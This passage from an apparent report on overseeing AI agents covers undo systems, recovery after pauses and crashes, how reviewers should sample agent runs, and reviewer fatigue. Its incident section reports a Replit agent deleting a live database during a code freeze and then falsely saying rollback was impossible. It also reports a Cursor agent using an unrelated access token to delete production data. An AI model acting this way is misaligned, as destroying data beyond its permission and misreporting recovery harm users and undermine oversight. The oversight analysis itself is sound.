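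A test of YoloFS used 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. Claude Code with YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In one of these, a tool that was supposed to check code style deleted two source files, and the agent judged this unusual and undid the deletion. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other.

In the remaining three tasks, the agent accepted the damage because it seemed to fit the job. One script copied the source code to a new location and deleted the original, which the agent took for normal deployment. YoloFS still held these changes for the user, but no users took part, so we can't tell from the test whether a person would have rejected them. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a damaged file stood out more than it would in a larger project.

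YoloFS did not obstruct ordinary work. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. It needed the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database, according to Fortune (2025). The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. A "code and action freeze" was in force, but the agent evidently still had the access needed to change live data.

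The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He tried one anyway and recovered the data, and in a post republished by LatestLY (2025) he wrote that "the rollback did work". The Stack (2025) pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback and starting work on a planning-only mode for the agent.

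A loss in April 2026 was harder to reverse. PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a credentials problem during a routine job in a test environment. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, hosted by Railway, that held the live database.

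PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it also permitted deletion. Abdelwahab confirms in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the token had the widest possible access. He writes that narrower tokens existed, but Railway had not made it obvious which to choose.

Crane believed the backups had disappeared with the volume, because Railway kept them in the same place. He restored a copy that was three months old and helped customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Because the copy was old, recent customers were still paying through the payment company Stripe but no longer had accounts in the database.

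Railway also kept off-site disaster backups, and it recovered the data by 27 April, three days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

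Neither Lemkin nor Crane knew what could be recovered when he needed to. The agent had given Lemkin a false answer, and Crane was still waiting to hear from Railway after 30 hours. Teams would do better to test recovery beforehand by deleting a dummy record and restoring it, ideally from a backup that the agent's credentials cannot reach.

In later cases, recovery also depended on the backup. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude deleted the professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, which he recovered through Dropbox. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes how a Swedish production's backup failed and the editors had to recut a whole season from raw footage. The broadcaster blamed "the human factor" rather than AI.

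### Research on undo for agents

Patil and colleagues proposed in 2024 that people should check the results of an agent's actions instead of approving the actions beforehand, because results are easier to judge. This requires a way to undo actions or limit the damage they can do, such as letting an agent read email but not send it. Their system could save a copy of an email before deleting it, so that the deletion could be undone. The idea has lasted, even though people in the Magentic-UI studies accepted many wrong results.

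Later systems plan how to undo steps in advance or record their actions so they can be reversed. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM (2025) prepares a compensating action for each workflow step and runs these compensating actions in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a list of executed actions, and a separate undo agent reverses them if a measure of severity gets worse.

Planarian, by Guo and colleagues, combines local snapshots with compensating actions for remote services. Before the agent changes a database, Planarian saves the old values of the affected rows, and afterwards it records which rows are new. To roll back, it restores the old values, deletes the new rows and returns the local files to the matching snapshot. It also notifies the agent of the rollback, since the agent's conversation still describes actions that have been undone. Planarian blocks any request it cannot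 reverse. The prototype can reverse only database commands, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the same data.

On 50 database tasks, Planarian added 3% to the total time. An agent playing a Mario game scored 15 times as high when it could return to earlier states. These results show that undo can be fast and that agents can use it to try again, but Guo and colleagues do not report how often Planarian recovers from real mistakes. Recovery rates are rarely measured, and the eight in 11 for YoloFS covers only files. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in 27 of 435 works, and a way to undo effects on the outside world in even fewer.

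### Resuming after a pause

A long pause makes it more likely that an approval is out of date when the agent resumes, even if the action has not changed. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) proposes checking the live state again just before an approved action runs. For the invoices, the software could look for new scans or bank entries and request approval again only if it finds any.

An action can also run twice if the program crashes after sending an email but before recording it, or if someone restores an earlier snapshot. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes research in which restoring a snapshot led to a double payment. A rollback should therefore leave the log of outside actions intact.

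Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five software frameworks that developers use to build agents and found that no two handled resuming a run the same way. According to the documentation for one of them, CrewAI, a restored run does not repeat completed work, but in the tests it did. Another, LangGraph, avoided repeating work after an ordinary pause but not after a crash.

A single approval could also trigger its action several times when several processes resumed the same paused run at once, as might happen if the owner tapped "approve" on both a phone and a laptop. In 36 of 40 test conditions, every process ran the action. Khan's repair records in shared storage that the approval has been used before it lets anything run. It allowed only one process to proceed in all ten repetitions on each of two storage systems.

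Payment services can partly prevent duplicate payments with an idempotency key, a unique code that the program attaches to a request. If the same code arrives again, the service returns the first result instead of paying twice. But *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) warns that services keep these keys only for a limited time. If a service deletes a key after 24 hours and the run resumes after a weekend, the service treats the repeated payment as new.

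### Does easy undo invite careless approval?

People may stop reviewing an agent's actions if they believe they can undo all of them. The tests of YoloFS and Planarian can't show whether this happens, because people didn't make the approvals in either. Two other studies offer some indirect evidence that it does. The practitioners in the study by Salerno and colleagues adjusted their scrutiny partly to an action's consequences, so an undo button would probably make them less careful. In Yan's experiment, people who had written their own rules went on to approve more of the overreaching actions they were asked about, possibly because they felt protected.

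Less scrutiny can still be a good trade. Suppose the reviewer's catch rate falls from h to h′ once undo is available, and undo reverses a share u of the harm that gets through. Lasting harm still falls if

u > (h − h′) / (1 − h′)

Undo has less to make up for, if it makes reviewers less careful, when they were already catching little. If their catch rate drops from 60% to 40%, undo has to reverse more than a third of the remaining harm to leave less harm overall. Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, so even if they stopped reading altogether, undo would only have to reverse more than 13.6% of the harm.

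The calculation changes for irreversible actions, where u is zero and any loss of care adds to the harm. Someone who has clicked through 50 reversible requests may approve the email just as carelessly, which is another reason to let reversible steps run without a prompt. The owner still has to read the diff before merging the agent's copy, because one careless click accepts every change.

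## How can a few people oversee long runs and many agents?

The owner of the invoice run has one agent and needs about an hour a month to check its work. Someone who directs 20 agents cannot spend an hour on each, so they have to decide which work to check and which to accept unread.

### How much agents produce at one company

Anthropic's report on its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August 2026 the agents that employees directed interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. The agents' hours leave out waits longer than 30 minutes, and the employees' hours assume a 40-hour week (Token Runner, *The Missing Junior*, 2026). According to Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), the agents' hours also include subagents, the helpers that an agent starts, so one request that keeps ten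 subagents busy for an hour would count as ten hours.

Reading everything the agents write would take even non-technical employees about half their working week. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) estimates the reading time by department, assuming a speed of 250 words a minute. An employee in marketing and communications would need 12 hours a week, one in legal, policy and trust 26, and one in finance and accounting 43. An employee in engineering and research would need 424 hours, more than ten working weeks. Much of this output is intermediate work that nobody needs to read, but even a tenth of an engineer's share would take a full working week to read.

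Employees have responded by spending more effort on managing agents. This "meta-work" includes writing instructions for groups of agents, having one agent review another and building tools to monitor them. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, reports that it rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes the 22% as a share of employees' time, but the figure is a share of sessions, because it comes from software that classified 2,000 one-line chat summaries.

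The study also found that in interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the figure as a share of time, as do Park and Dominguez, but the blurb for Quiroz-Gutierrez's article gives it as 80% of delays, which is a different claim. The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because people may leave a session open while they do something else, and Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

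These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and it has not released the raw data. Bot Mutiny relays criticism that researchers made to the Guardian. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said that the study read like the work of a company that wants to sell shares, and that no outside auditor had assessed it. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute found it strange to call human attention a "bottleneck". The word implies that the agents' output is worth having and that people are holding it up, but if much of the output is wrong or unnecessary, the delay protects the company.

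### Why a fully occupied reviewer is a bad sign

Suppose a person needs five minutes on average to answer an agent's request. They could answer 12 an hour in theory, but requests don't arrive at convenient intervals. If a is the average time to answer and u is the share of the hour spent answering, a standard queueing model gives

average wait before the person starts = a × u / (1 − u)

| Requests per hour | Share of the hour spent answering | Average wait |
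|---|---|---|
| 8 | 67% | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 25 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 55 minutes |

The model assumes that requests arrive at random, that answering times vary widely, and that new requests keep coming while others wait. In practice, agents that are waiting send fewer new requests, so the queue would grow more slowly than the model predicts. The general pattern still holds, so a team that wants quick answers has to leave its reviewers some spare time. A reviewer with a long queue will also be tempted to shorten it by approving requests without reading them.

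Answering urgent requests first (triage) greatly shortens their wait and delays the others only slightly. If one of the ten requests an hour is urgent and the person always answers it next, the average wait for urgent requests falls from 25 minutes to less than five. The average wait for the other requests rises from 25 minutes to about 27.

Agents are poor at saying which requests are urgent. One Anthropic engineer, whom Hochstein quotes, compared them to children who ask for help opening a juice box with as much alarm as if they were bleeding. Software could instead set each request's priority from the type of action and its deadline. Invoices that an agent has marked as paid need checking before the next round of payments, while a question about column widths can wait until tomorrow.

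### What experienced users do differently

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode was the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%.

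More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. This would mean they have learned which parts of the work need their attention. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some support, since it found that people with more expertise in a subject got more work out of Claude per instruction. They may delegate more because they know what is safe to delegate.

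The same figures are compatible with growing complacency. Users who approve every action can object at the prompt, so they have little need to interrupt. Once they switch the prompts off, they can object only by interrupting, so their interruptions would rise even if they objected less often overall.

Longer turns could also explain the increase. If a user has the same small chance of interrupting after each action, doubling the number of actions per turn raises a 5% interruption rate per turn to 9.75%, even though the user is no more alert. An earlier study by Anthropic found that the number of actions Claude Code took between human inputs roughly doubled in six months of 2025, from about 10 to about 20. The study did not compare new users with experienced ones, so it shows only that a change of this size is plausible.

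People often interrupt for reasons other than catching errors. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusually heavy users who may have supervised differently from the start.

Choosing between the two readings would require knowing which errors each group missed. A company could plant the same error in the work of new and experienced users and compare how many in each group noticed it.

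Anthropic, which sells an agent that mandatory approvals would slow down, concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action. It says regulators should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. The advice against requiring approval fits the results of Anthropic's later experiment, in which most testers approved a dangerous command. The advice to rely on monitoring needs evidence that monitoring catches more problems than approving each action does, and interruption rates don't provide it.

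People seem to be less involved in harder work. Some human involvement was evident in 87% of the actions agents took on the simplest tasks through Anthropic's API, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Claude made these judgements and tended to overestimate involvement. Claude partly compensates by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but this helps only when the agent detects its own uncertainty.

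### How many runs fail

The right amount of review depends on how often the work is wrong, and agents still get demanding work wrong very often. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

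Some failures are obvious because the agent gives up or the program crashes. The reviewer has to find the ones where the work looks finished but is wrong. OpenAI's figures don't separate the two kinds of failure, so the last column of the table assumes that half of all failures are obvious.

| Work | Success rate | Share of finished-looking work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks of two to four hours | 46% | 37% |
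| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 12% |
| Code that serves models | 25% | 60% |

At these rates, someone has to check every result that matters, and spot checks would only confirm what the team already knows. Using one review policy for all three kinds of work would also be a mistake, because a team that learned to trust its agents on training runs would be badly wrong to trust them on the code.

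The success rate on the research tasks doubled in seven months, so a team should measure its own rates again every few months. But better agents don't necessarily mean less review. If the success rate rises from 46% to 73% while the number of runs doubles, the number of failures stays the same, and they are harder to find because they make up a smaller share of the runs.

### Which runs to check first

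Suppose an accounting firm runs the invoice agent once a week for each of its 1,000 clients, and its staff have time to check 100 of those runs. Fifty of the 1,000 runs contain a serious error. If the staff choose 100 runs at random and recognise every error they see, they will find about five of the fifty.

The staff can find more errors by using the automatic checks described earlier. Suppose these checks flag 150 runs for failed sums, illegible scans, new suppliers or problems reported by a second model, and those runs contain 35 of the 50 errors. If the staff check 80 flagged runs and 20 random ones from the other 850, they will find about 19 errors in the same time.

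They could find about 23 errors by spending all their time on flagged runs, but they would never learn about the 15 errors a week that the flags miss. If they check 20 unflagged runs at random each week, after 15 weeks they will have checked 300 and found about five errors. That is enough to show that the flags miss some errors, and perhaps on what kind of invoice.

The order of review should also depend on how much damage an error could do. A run with a 10% chance of a $200 error has an expected loss of $20, while one with a 1% chance of a $50,000 error has an expected loss of $500. Reviewers should check the second run first, even though it is much less likely to be wrong.

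A good interface saves time on the runs that staff do open. With AgentGUI, for example, people were faster at looking up facts about runs of up to 40 minutes. The interface matters more for long runs than for short ones, but long runs are still rare in Claude Code. In Anthropic's data, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes.

### What a clean sample shows

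If staff check 100 random runs and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that at most about 3% of all runs are faulty. If a share p of all runs is faulty, the chance of drawing n sound ones in a row is (1 − p)^n. For n = 100, this chance falls to 5% when p is 2.95%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs checked gives roughly the same limit. A firm with 1,000 runs a week could still have nearly 30 faulty ones.

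The same formula gives the number of runs to check for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault. The last column uses the catch rate from the third Magentic-UI study, in which people rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers.

| True fault rate | Runs needed if the reviewer catches every fault | Runs needed at a catch rate of 13 in 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 110 |
| 1% | 299 | 552 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,530 |
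| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 55,000 |

At the lower catch rate, finding no faults in 100 runs would put the upper bound on the fault rate at about 5.4% instead of 3%. A firm can't calculate this bound without knowing its reviewers' catch rate.

The sample also has to be random and to come from the work in question. A hundred runs without errors for clients with tidy records are little evidence of how well the agent will handle a client who sends photographs of crumpled receipts. If the developer moves the agent to a new model, the earlier samples no longer show how the firm's agent performs.

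Sampling fails against rare, severe harm. If one run in 10,000 sends a client's bank records to a stranger, a firm with 52,000 runs a year can expect about five such leaks. Staff who check a random tenth of the runs would have a 59% chance of missing all five. Even if they found one, the records would already have been sent.

Preventing such a leak takes access limits and approval gates, and irreversible actions may be rare enough to make gates practical. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions through its developer interface appeared irreversible, which would mean two or three in a run of 300 steps. But the estimate is based on Claude's assessment of single actions, so it leaves out harm that builds up over several actions.

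### Relaxing review in stages

A medical pilot in Utah shows how an organisation can reduce review gradually. In October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

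In the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it. In the second, the patient may already be using the treatment, but the physician can still correct the mistake. In the third, which uses sampling, nobody looks at most decisions, and the sample mainly shows whether the error rate is rising.

The arithmetic above applies to each stage. If the first 100 prescriptions were all sound, up to 3% of later ones could still be wrong. After 500 sound prescriptions, up to 0.6% could be. A harmful reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 would probably not appear.

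This may be acceptable for acne, because the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm from mistakes the physicians never see. The same three stages would be reckless for an AI that could prescribe any drug, however well its first 500 patients did.

A firm that copied this scheme should tie each stage to the errors found as well as the number of cases. One error among the first 100 cases would raise the upper bound on the error rate from 3% to about 4.7%, and the firm should decide in advance whether that is good enough to continue. It should also decide what would send it back a stage, such as a serious error, a new version of the model or a new kind of client. Without such a rule, the firm is likely only to loosen review, because each month without problems will seem to justify checking less.

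### Where the checking goes

When a person supervises an agent less, some of the checking moves to before the run, when people write the agent's instructions. Dominguez reports that the number of standing instructions for agents at Anthropic grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year, and someone has to write those and keep them correct. Some of the checking also moves to the people who build monitors, which is one reason meta-work has grown.

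Some of the time a reviewer saves by checking less becomes work for someone later in the process. If the owner stops comparing invoices with scans, the accountant may be the one who finds the mistake. Suppose the owner saves an hour a month, and each missed error takes the accountant three hours to fix. If one error gets through every ten months, together they save an average of 42 minutes a month. If one gets through every other month, they lose an average of 30 minutes a month. In both cases the owner would record a saving of an hour a month.

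This is a good argument against judging an agent by the time its user saves, but it doesn't prove that the total amount of checking stays constant. A rule that compares the bank total with the matched payments takes an hour to write and then works on every run. Checking can also become unnecessary as agents improve.

An Anthropic study compared code that agents wrote with code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and directory, and found no difference in how often engineers later removed or reversed it. The agents' code therefore did not obviously leave a larger share of mistakes for others to fix. But engineers committed about five times as much code as in December 2025, which at a constant rate means about five times as many reversals. The comparison also misses faults that nobody has noticed yet.

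To know whether it has saved work, a company should therefore count the hours of everyone who handles the result, including those who write the instructions, answer the agents and fix the errors.

### How reviewers lose skill and interest

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that agents cause their overseers to lose both the skill to judge the work and their engagement with it. The loss of engagement fits the experiment on permission prompts, where the share of testers who blocked a dangerous command fell as sessions went on. Skill is harder to measure, because a reviewer who no longer understands the work may approve it as confidently as one who does.

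Bainbridge explained in 1983 that people lose manual skills they don't use, so an experienced operator may become less skilled after years of monitoring. Yet operators have to take over when the work is difficult and requires more skill than routine work did.

In a slower version of this problem, people never acquire the skill. At Anthropic, junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires, and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. Hochstein notes that managers there want judgement and autonomy more than expertise in a particular field, and worries that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually have no seniors. Baker called the approach "shortsighted". These figures don't show that anyone at Anthropic has become worse at reviewing. The company's total technical hiring was still growing, and some juniors may learn faster with an agent than without one. But people have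 usually developed judgement about code by writing it and seeing it fail, and it is unclear what will replace that experience.

Four remedies seem worth trying, although the evidence for them is uneven.

**Planted errors** give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate when there are few of them. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. Planting errors may also raise the catch rate, because it makes errors less rare. In the bell-curve model of permission prompts, raising the share of harmful prompts from one in 50 to one in ten would raise the catch rate from 17% to 46%, but the reviewer would also block 1.8% of safe prompts instead of 0.2%. This assumes that reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones. If planted errors are easier to spot, the measured catch rate will be too high. The software must also prevent a planted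 error from taking effect if a reviewer approves it.

**Rotation** should help if reviewers miss errors because they are tired. It will help less if they miss errors because errors are rare, since a fresh reviewer will see them just as rarely. If a long run is handed over halfway, the new reviewer also has to learn what has happened so far. It may be better to rotate people between reviewing the work and doing it. Bainbridge suggested giving operators direct control for a short period in each shift. The accounting firm's staff could likewise process a few clients' invoices by hand each week, which would maintain their skill and produce results to compare with the agent's.

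**Protected time** is time set aside for review, which people otherwise fit into whatever time is left over. The median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, on top of managing agents. A team can work out how many runs it can check from the hours its reviewers have. If they have ten hours a week and a proper check takes half an hour, they can check 20 runs a week. If the team starts 40, half will go unchecked, and it should deliberately choose the ones where a check matters least.

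**Authority to stop work** requires a stop control that works and a workplace where reviewers feel free to use it. Summer Yue lacked the first when she could not stop her agent from her phone. A reviewer may also have a working stop button but be afraid to press it. One Anthropic employee described constant pressure to "move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything", and someone under that pressure may hesitate to halt 20 agents over a suspicion. A manager who wants reviewers to stop real faults has to accept false alarms without blaming whoever raised them.
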